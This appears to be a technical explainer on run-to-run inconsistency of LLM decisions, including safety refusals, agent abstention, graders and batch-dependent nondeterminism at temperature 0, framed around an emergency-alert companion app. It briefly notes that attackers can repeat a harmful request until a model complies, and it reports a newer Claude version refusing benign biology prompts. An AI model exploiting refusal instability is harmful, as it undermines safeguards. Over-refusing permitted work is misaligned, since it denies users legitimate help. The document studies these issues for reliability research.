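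The programming runs of Bjarnason and colleagues have this uneven pattern. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, five independent attempts would give at least one success on 88% of tasks and five successes on 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

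Earlier checks can also change later ones. Mehta notes that runs stop being independent when they share tools that keep state, such as a database that earlier runs have modified. The companion app might save a note after each check. If it saves a note at noon that the user may have a head injury, the model will read that note at every hourly check afterward. Suppose the note raises the chance of a false alarm from 1% to 5% at each of the remaining 12 checks. The chance of at least one false alarm over the day is then 52%. A note that the user seemed fine could instead make an alarm less likely, even when the user's condition is getting worse.

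If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is between 1% and 24%, however the checks depend on one another. Assuming the checks are independent gives 21%, which is near the top of that range and so is a reasonable number to plan with. For missed alerts, assuming independence is optimistic. If one check misses 10% of the people in danger, two independent checks together miss 1% of them, but two checks that make the same mistakes still miss 10%.

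## How often do safety decisions flip at low temperature?

In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), small open models answered each harmful request five times at a temperature of 0.3, and changed their decision about whether to refuse on about one request in seven. This choice resembles the companion app's decision about whether to send an alert, because in both cases the model reads a text, assesses a possible harm, and either acts or holds back.

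Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, as full compliance, or as partial compliance, such as limited help with warnings. The table shows the share of requests whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

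| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Larsen did not test 0.2. A straight line between the averages at 0 and 0.3 would put it at about 12%. More than half of the increase between 0 and 1.0 happens below 0.3, so a developer who chooses 0.2 over greedy decoding probably gives up a good part of the available consistency. (The flips at temperature 0 come from the way servers compute and from the judge, not from sampling.)

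Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced flips less than the formula for one-token answers predicts. Under that formula, if a model refuses a request on 70% of runs at T = 1, the chance of at least one flip in five runs is 83% at T = 1 and 25% at T = 0.3. Llama's flip rate fell by about half, and Qwen 3's hardly changed. This is probably partly because a refusal is many tokens long, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. Errors by the judge also contribute, because lowering the tested model's temperature does not remove them.

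A cautious model can also be inconsistent. Qwen 3 refused 92.5% of the time, more than any other model, and had the highest flip rate at a temperature of 0.3. Gemma refused least often, at 78.5%, and had the lowest flip rate.

### The stability index

A flip rate counts a request with one odd answer in twenty the same as a request whose answers split evenly. Larsen's Safety Stability Index distinguishes the two by measuring the share of a request's responses that have the most common label. For one request for copyrighted content, the twenty responses across all temperatures were 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 cases of full compliance, so the index is 11/20, or 0.55. A value of 1 means that all the labels agree, and with three labels the index can't fall below a third.

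Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree. By that standard, the share of unstable requests ranged from 6.7% for Gemma to 12.0% for Qwen 2.5. The share with at least one flip in 20 responses was higher, from 18.4% to 27.7%.

The average index within a single temperature falls only from 0.977 at 0 to 0.942 at 1.0, because most requests score exactly 1 at every temperature. At 0.3 the average index is 0.959, which is 0.041 short of 1, and the 13.9% of requests that flipped account for the whole shortfall. Those requests fell short by an average of about 0.29, or one or two responses out of five. The same calculation gives nearly the same result at 0 and at 1.0, so a higher temperature made more requests flip but did not make the responses to those requests split more evenly.

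These numbers also give a rough estimate of how often two runs disagree. If one of the five responses to a request differs from the rest, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and if two differ, at least 6 do. About half of the pairs therefore disagree on a request that flipped, which works out to about 7% of pairs across all requests at a temperature of 0.3.

### Which requests flipped

Decisions on requests for copyrighted material flipped most often. Of 112 such requests, 89% were unstable, with an average index of 0.57. About 22% of the 118 requests about hacking were unstable, as were 20% of the 30 about misinformation. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable, and their average index was 0.99. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm, while models may be uncertain whether reproducing a copyrighted passage does any harm.

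The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and does not name the model behind these figures. The unstable requests about copyright, hacking and misinformation alone add up to about 132, more than the paper reports for any single model, so Larsen may have counted some requests under two topics.

The steadiness on self-harm doesn't necessarily carry over to the companion app. A request for help with self-harm should clearly be refused. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a remark about a fall justifies a text to the emergency contact, so that decision is more like the copyright question. The wording may matter too. Requests with obvious alarm words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable, and requests of several sentences were slightly less so. Both correlations are weak (0.18 and −0.21), but they point towards less stable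 decisions for a long conversation about feeling dizzy.

### How many runs a test needs

Larsen also calculated how often the verdict from a small number of runs matches the majority verdict of all five. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge.

| Temperature | One run per request | Three runs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
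| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen advises one run per request under greedy decoding, three at a low temperature and more at higher temperatures, where three runs agree with the majority of five only about 95% of the time. A test that mixes runs from several temperatures needs ten runs. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because the five runs include the ones being compared with their majority.

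The advice suits someone who wants to know what a model usually does, but a developer of an alerting agent also needs to know what the agent does occasionally. If the companion app sends a needless alert on 5% of runs, three runs will show no alert 86% of the time. Larsen raises a similar concern about attackers, who can repeat a request until the model complies. In the 454 cases where a model fully complied with a request at least once in twenty runs, the median expected number of tries needed was two.

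### From three labels to two

Some of Larsen's flips are between a refusal and a hedged answer, which has no equivalent in a decision about whether to send an alert. Larsen therefore rescored the responses with only two labels, compliance and refusal. Over all twenty runs, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. If the rate falls by the same proportions at a temperature of 0.3, a two-way decision would flip on about 6% to 10% of requests in five runs.

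Some of the remaining flips come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses, character for character, to 154 of the requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0, and would have caused about 51 if it was equally inconsistent on the other requests. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of 643 such requests. Larsen couldn't run this check for Gemma or Qwen 3.

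The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. Llama's flip rate over twenty runs was 27.3% with Claude as the judge and 32% with the larger Llama model. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the combined flip rate for Llama and Qwen 2.5 fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That filter may also have removed real changes of decision, since judges tend to differ on borderline responses. A decision about sending a message doesn't need a judge, because the app's log records whether the message went out.

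### Compressed models

Developers often compress open models before running them. Quantization does this by storing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested whether compression and temperature make each other's effects worse. They ran nine models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses, roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, bit width and temperature.

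By itself, compressing the models to 4 bits left the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature had a larger effect on consistency. Among vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

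The two settings did not systematically amplify each other. Prasad and Pal's index of compound degradation ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where values below zero mean that the two settings together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. A developer who runs a 4-bit model at a temperature of 0.2 has little reason to expect the combination to do more damage than that sum.

Quantizing a model can change its individual answers. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared 50 quantized models with their originals on tests of social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

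### Why the average can stay the same

Several studies, most of which measured averages, have found that temperature has little effect on performance. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked exam answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Without a reference solution, its average error stayed between 18.5% and 19.7% of the marks. A false reference solution raised the error to about 36%, so what the model read affected its error far more than the temperature did.

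Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, found that a higher temperature made text classification less repeatable without improving it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared safety at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Models based on Llama were always more harmful on average at 0.7, while models based on Mistral showed no discernible difference.

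*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) is closer to the companion app, because its models had to flag problems and could raise false alarms or miss something. GPT-5.4 looked for flaws in requirements, the statements of what a system has to do. The median share of its flags that were correct stayed between 32% and 34% at five temperatures from 0 to 1.0. But the share of flawed requirements that it missed ranged from 50% to 80% across runs at temperature 0, and from 47% to 80% at 0.3. Temperature seems to make no difference here, but a developer who looked only at the medians might not realize how much the model's results vary between runs.

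An average shows only the net change. If 50 conversations switch from an alert to no alert and another 50 switch the other way, the app sends the same number of alerts, but 100 people get a different decision.

Suppose the companion app reads 1,000 conversations. In 900 of them it never sends an alert, and in the other 100 it sends an alert half the time. Each pass through the conversations produces about 50 alerts, usually within 5 of that number, so the alert rate stays near 5%. But the decisions differ between any two passes for about 50 conversations, and over five passes about 94 conversations flip at least once.

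Changing the temperature can alter the chance of an alert in each conversation without changing the average number of alerts. For example, the app might handle 100 conversations with a 60% chance of an alert at T = 1 and 100 with a 40% chance, each decided by a one-token answer. At T = 0.2 the chances become 88% and 12%, but the app sends 100 alerts on average at both temperatures. At the lower temperature, two runs disagree less than half as often, and the second group's chance of an alert falls by more than two thirds. An unchanged average therefore doesn't show that temperature has no effect on individual cases.

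In Larsen's results, the models flipped most often at a temperature of 1.0, even though they fully complied with the smallest share of harmful requests (3.0%) at that setting. Judging by the compliance rate alone, someone would pick 1.0 as the safest setting. Larsen suspects that the responses at high temperature were less coherent, and so less useful to someone with harmful intentions.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports both the average shift and the flip rate for high-stakes academic, financial and medical decisions. The average shift was −0.1% at temperatures of both 0 and 0.7, while the flip rate was 6.3% at 0 and 2.9% at 0.7. The two experiments used different sets of models, so these results don't show that greedy decoding causes more flips.

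### Larger and newer models

Larsen tested four small models and leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on stronger models. It tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, using 263 pairs of tasks generated by an automated pipeline. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task differs in a single detail, such as missing information or a tool that fails, and the agent should decline or ask a question. Half of the pairs involve actions that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

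The whole test was repeated with three models. A flip here means the agent passed a task on one run and failed it on another.

| Model | Temperature | Runs | Flip rate, should act | Flip rate, should decline | Chance that two runs disagree, should decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | provider's default | 3 | 9.6% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 3 | 23.2% | 37.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 2 | 2.4% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

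The last column can be calculated from the one before it, because when a decision flips over three runs, two of the three pairs of runs always disagree. This column allows a fairer comparison between models with different numbers of runs. Kimi was far less consistent at temperature 0 than GPT-5.5 was at its default setting, so model choice can matter more than temperature.

All three models flipped more often on tasks where they should have declined to act than on tasks where they should have acted. The companion app would therefore be less consistent in conversations where nobody needs help, raising false alarms on some runs but not others. These flips were hard to see in the averages. GPT-5.5 correctly declined 61.3%, 63.7% and 64.2% of the time in its three runs, but its decision flipped on 41 of those 253 tasks.

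Some of these flips did not change what the agent did. Liu and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent holds back without telling the user why, so an agent that takes no action on two runs but explains why on only one of them has flipped. A model judged the agents' final messages, which adds some noise, as it did in Larsen's study.

Gemini 3 Flash was much steadier on a simpler task. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), it assigned urgency levels to emergency patients from descriptions of them. On a second run at temperature 0, it changed its answer for 2 of 499 patients (0.4%), each time by one level. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison with its 8.0% in *AgentAbstain*, but the gap is consistent with most of the variation arising while an agent works through several steps with tools.

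What the model reads can also affect how stable a triage decision is. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested four medical triage methods on 50 scenarios, running each method ten times per scenario. When the model searched the web for advice, its answer changed at least once in 13 scenarios. A system that followed a selected medical guideline step by step chose the right urgency band on all ten runs in 47 scenarios.

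Models can also be very consistent when choosing between two options, even when there is no right answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) gave twenty models 225 short dilemmas in which both options were acceptable. Most models answered each dilemma 30 times at temperature 0, and their answers barely varied. The researchers treat the resulting 6,750 answers per model as 225 observations, since the repeats add almost no information.

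Other forced choices are less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1.0. For the median question, 4% to 6% of the verdicts went against the majority, but for each model there were 8 questions on which more than 20% did. When the same models scored the answers separately, the average gap between the two answers was less than half a point out of ten, so the models were often choosing between answers they rated almost equally. The order of the two answers also varied between trials, and at least one of the models favoured whichever came first, so sampling doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Greedy decoding reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it.

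There is some evidence that strong models' refusal decisions have become very consistent. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about biological research, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 gave different decisions in only 6 of 705 matched trials. If either version's decisions had often flipped between runs, the two would have disagreed more often. Version 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of those were benign. Decisions changed in 112 of the 705 trials, so a developer who had measured almost no flips on version 4.6 would still have seen about one decision in six change after updating to version 4.7.

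## Why do answers still change at temperature 0?

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the scores can still differ slightly between runs because the server adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. This usually doesn't affect the answer. But when "yes" and "no" have almost the same score, the rounding can change which one is higher, and greedy decoding picks the higher one. The order of addition can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so their number may affect whether the companion app texts the emergency contact about the fall.

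### From rounding to other users' traffic

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. In that format, 1230 plus 23.4 makes 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, doesn't fit. This rounding means that the order of additions can change the result. Adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010.

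Real formats have smaller errors, but a model computes each logit through a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, can split a sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the partial totals. How they split the sum determines the order of the additions.

That split often depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time in a batch, which makes much better use of the chip. With a large batch, there is enough work for each core of the chip to add up whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may divide each sum among several cores. The same conversation can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

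Thinking Machines Lab concludes that nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0 mainly because the load on their servers varies. These servers lack batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests normally gives the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests. A popular explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add the numbers in an unpredictable order, but the lab shows that this is not what usually happens. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

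Servers often keep their intermediate results for text they have already processed. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that this, like batch size, changes how the additions are grouped. If the companion app sends the same conversation twice, the server may compute all of it the first time and only the end the second time.

A batch of one doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran one prompt by itself through the model Qwen3-8B on one type of GPU. Greedy decoding produced different texts across runs until they switched off a default software component.

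### Why a tiny change matters only near a tie

In one of those runs, a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. This is the smallest drop possible from 24.625 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that models commonly use, because BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

In one run reported by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The logit gap between the two tokens was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second, so one step in BF16 was enough to turn a lead of nearly six percentage points into a tie. If the companion app's model gives "yes" a 53% chance at T = 1, it is also one such step from a tie.

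Greedy decoding turns a tiny change in the gap into a full reversal, because the answer is always "yes" just above zero and always "no" just below it. At T = 0.2 the chance of a yes changes gradually. The slope of the two-option formula is

dp(yes) / d(gap) = p(yes) × (1 − p(yes)) / T

The product p(yes) × (1 − p(yes)) is at most 0.25, which it reaches when yes and no are equally likely. At T = 0.2 the slope is therefore at most 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25, so a change of e in the gap moves the probability by at most 1.25e. A step of 0.125 moves it by at most about 16 percentage points. The table shows the effect of rounding that lowers the gap by one such step.

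| Probability of yes at T = 1, before the step | Greedy decoding, before and after | Probability of yes at T = 0.2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | yes, then no | 57%, then 42% |
| 60% | yes, then yes | 88%, then 80% |
| 90% | yes, then yes | 99.998%, then 99.997% |

This doesn't make 0.2 the more consistent setting, because sampling at 0.2 brings back the random draw. Suppose rounding can move the gap between the yes and no logits by up to 0.125. Greedy decoding can then change its answer only if the probability of a yes at T = 1 is between about 47% and 53%. At T = 0.2, the less likely answer has at least a 1% chance of being sampled whenever that probability is between about 28% and 72%, a range about seven times as wide.

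In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the noise directly by running test questions 50 times each in batches with other questions, using four models and four kinds of chip. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were above roughly 10–20% and below roughly 80–90%. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1% moved by as much as 5 points.

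The rounding noise was similar in all four models and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If that holds for still larger models, a stronger model will have similar rounding noise. Its answers will flip less often only if it has fewer near-ties between possible next tokens or writes shorter answers.

### How one token changes the rest

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on the large open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random match less than 8% of the time. With batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 texts were identical.

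All the texts began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, and the experiment counts them as different texts even though they may lead to the same decision. The length of the output also matters, because the lab would have found no variation if it had stopped after 100 tokens.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern when they reran 350 requests in changing batches. Outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost nothing in common, position by position. Suppose each token has one chance in 1,000 of coming out differently. A one-token answer then changes 0.1% of the time, but a text of 1,000 tokens changes 63% of the time. (In reality most tokens have practically no chance of changing, and a few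 near-ties have a large one.)

Models that reason at length are therefore more exposed to rounding errors. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 500 maths problems with greedy decoding, using 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The model's text differed between set-ups on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but on 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

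Even in BF16, the model's accuracy on those 500 problems had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across set-ups. On another test with 30 hard problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, compared with less than 2 for a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length.

### Legal questions with two possible answers

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested decisions that follow a long written analysis. They used 500 US federal appeals cases in which the three judges had split two to one. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that the tested models would not simply recall the real outcome.

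Three models then received each question 20 times at temperature 0. They reasoned step by step before answering a follow-up question about which party should win. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

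All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The percentages also depend on the strict definition, since GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions on which only one or a few of the 20 answers differed.

Claude was by far the most consistent of the three, but it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o did. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question and found no unsound analysis in them. The model had given more weight to an argument in one run than in another. The companion app could vary in the same way, giving more weight to the dizziness in one run and to the user's wish not to bother anyone in another.

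Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 12 expected if instability in one model were unrelated to instability in the others. So most of the instability depended on the model. Developers therefore can't assume that a replacement model will have the same borderline conversations as the old one.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not determine the cause, because the companies don't disclose how they run their models. Varying batches are a likely explanation, but the companies may also have sent some calls to different hardware.

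### Pass or fail

A safety grader's decision is more like the companion app's, since it reads a text and returns one of two verdicts. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested the grader in aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature, so it ran at the provider's default of 1.0, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs.

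Tamba made 690 calls in all, to models of three tiers from two providers. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not end them. Even with top-k set to 1, which forces greedy decoding, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still got different verdicts. Seven items are too few to estimate a rate. The missing setting is perhaps the more useful finding for the companion app's developers, who should check that the temperature they chose actually reaches the model. (Some newer models no longer accept one.)

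Recent models still vary at temperature 0. *LifeSearch* (2026) compared graders on 402 pass-or-fail items, with three runs each. Setting the temperature to 0 raised self-consistency from 94.5% to 98.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 91.3% to 94.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The variation was larger in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), where the model Kimi K3 judged at temperature 0 whether chatbot replies were usable. Over three passes, 18 of 100 items got different verdicts. The judge saw the replies of several chatbots in shuffled order, so if the order differed between passes, the changed input may explain some of the variation.

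*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) suggests that such changes aren't necessarily a fault. Its judges had to pick the safer of two answers, and a changed vote at temperature 0 meant that their scores for the two were close. The answers may have been about equally safe, and the paper recommends repeating the comparison and averaging the results. Averaging suits a research score, but the companion app has to either text the contact or not, and the outcomes can be very different for the person who fell even when the scores are almost equal.

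### Refusals under changing batches

The lowest figures come from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper. Kadadekar gave the same models the same prompts under different batch conditions, always with greedy decoding, and checked whether the outcome changed. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into complying, and questions designed to reveal social bias.

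The first experiment covered 31,410 scored responses from three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring found a change in 0.51% of the safety results, compared with 0.14% for ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. A single reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

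Across 15 models, the rate of safety flips ranged from zero to 2.39%. These figures come from automatic scoring without the same correction, so they are probably too high, but they suggest that some models are much more sensitive than others. Models whose wording changed more between batch conditions also tended to have more flips (correlation 0.91). A developer can therefore get an early warning by comparing texts, without judging whether a decision was right.

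The main direction of the flips differed between experiments. In the comparison of 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. But in an experiment that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 flips went towards the unsafe answer. The companion app's developers therefore can't assume that rounding errors will cause extra alerts more often than missed ones.

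Kadadekar also tested whether batching caused the changes. He took 55 responses from the first experiment that had changed between conditions and reran them in the serving program vLLM, once in its normal mode and once in batch-invariant mode. In normal mode, 22 of the 55 decisions flipped, while in batch-invariant mode none did and the texts were identical. This is good evidence that batching caused the flips, although the test covered only three small models on one type of GPU.

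### Why the figures range from 0.16% to 50%

Two more tests used ordinary tasks. Qi and colleagues took 188 requests in which a model had to call a function, as an agent does when it sends a message, and changed the composition of the batch. The call changed for 2 of the requests. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

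| Task at temperature 0 | Cases | Text before the decision | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful or tricky prompts | standard test prompts | little or none | 0.16% (corrected) |
| Calling a function | standard test requests | little or none | 1.1% |
| School maths problems | standard test problems | usually a short solution | 2.5% |
| Deciding a legal dispute | cases that had divided judges | a long analysis | 10.6% to 50.4% |

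Much of the difference probably comes from how borderline the cases were. Most standard test prompts have a clear answer, which a rounding error can't reverse. Kadadekar's results show how much the selection of cases matters even with the same models. The corrected flip rate was 0.16% in the full set, but 40% among the 55 responses that had already changed once.

The amount of reasoning probably matters as well. A refusal is usually apparent from the first few words, so two runs have few earlier tokens at which to diverge. The legal analyses ran to hundreds of tokens, which gave the runs many more chances to diverge. None of these studies varied case difficulty and reasoning length separately, so it isn't clear which contributed more.

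Running each legal question 20 times also inflates the higher figures. Larsen found 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B with five runs per request, which falls between the lowest and highest figures.

If the companion app answers with a single token and most conversations are clear, its overall rate should be near the low end. If it reasons at length about conversations like the one about the fall, the rate for those could be near the high end. Even at 0.16%, a service that reads 100,000 conversations a day would have about 160 whose outcome could change with the server's traffic.

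### What it costs to remove the variation

Batch-invariant computation always adds up the numbers for a request in the same order, even when a different order would be faster. With the first version from Thinking Machines Lab, a server took 55 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds normally. An improved version took 42 seconds.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode is about 34% slower on average, with slowdowns of 24% to 55% in individual tests. With this mode on, prompts that had produced up to 18 different outputs over 50 trials produced only one. The mode also accepts a seed for each request, so outputs sampled at T = 0.2 are repeatable too. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

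Deterministic mode can cause a larger slowdown when only a few requests need it. Gond and colleagues found that running SGLang entirely in this mode reduced its throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second, by 24% to 36%. When they ran 11 requests together and only one had to be repeatable, throughput fell by 56%, from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because the mode applies to the whole batch.

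Their system, LLM-42, writes tokens in the normal fast way and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If a recomputed token differs, the system discards the text from that point and continues from the corrected token. It does this only for requests that a developer has marked. In the same test with 11 requests, it reached 911 tokens per second, a loss of about 2%. The companion app could mark only its sending decisions. A one-token decision wouldn't need the check, because LLM-42 already computes the first token of a marked request in a repeatable way.

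Newer systems have reduced the slowdown further. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast methods and hold constant only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. On servers with four GPUs, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, while the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Qi and colleagues give a protected request the same position and amount of space in every batch, which added less than 1% to the response time compared with ordinary batching in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

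Running the model in FP32 also removes most of the variation, but Yuan and colleagues note that it doubles memory use and running time. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and the text differed between set-ups on less than 3.4% of the problems.

Even a batch-invariant server guarantees the same answer only while its hardware and software stay the same. After an upgrade, a conversation where yes and no were nearly tied may switch to the opposite answer and then get that answer every time. A developer who uses a hosted model usually can't turn on batch invariance, because the provider decides how its servers add up the numbers.

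## Is a consistent decision a reliable one?

Even if a server gives the companion app the same answer to the same conversation every time, that answer can be wrong. The consistency also applies only to that exact text. The next person who falls will describe it in different words and may get a different answer.

### How often are consistent answers right?

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times out of ten. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, which has five options per question and uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. The paper's total of 26 models counts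 eight twice because they appear in both tests, so there are 18 different models. Some of the general knowledge results are below.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Share of consistent answers that were right | Share of all questions answered consistently but wrongly | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 22% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 7% | 61.6% |
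| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 74% | 55% | 33% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 34% | 71% | 10% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 15% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 10% | 82.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 99% | 71% | 29% | 70.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 98% | 71% | 29% | 67.9% |

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised accuracy by about three points but tripled the share of questions it consistently got wrong. Mixtral was consistent on almost every question, so its consistent answers were right about as often as its answers overall. When a model is this consistent, consistency doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

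Consistency is weaker evidence of reliability at a low temperature, as the two-option formula shows. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time at T = 1, the chance that this answer passes the nine-out-of-ten test is 15% at T = 1, 90% at T = 0.3 and 99% at T = 0.2. At T = 1, most answers that pass have a large logit gap. At lower temperatures, answers with a modest gap also pass, and these are wrong more often.

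This only helps if the model tends to be right when its lead is large, because a model that strongly favours a wrong answer will repeat it at any ordinary temperature. On the medical questions, a higher temperature often didn't make the consistent answers more accurate. BioMistral-7B, a small model trained further on medical text, was consistent on 75% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, and 34% of those answers were right. At 0.7, it was consistent on 34% of the questions, and 20% of those answers were right.

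An extended version of the paper, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), adds that models with almost identical accuracy can differ widely in consistency.

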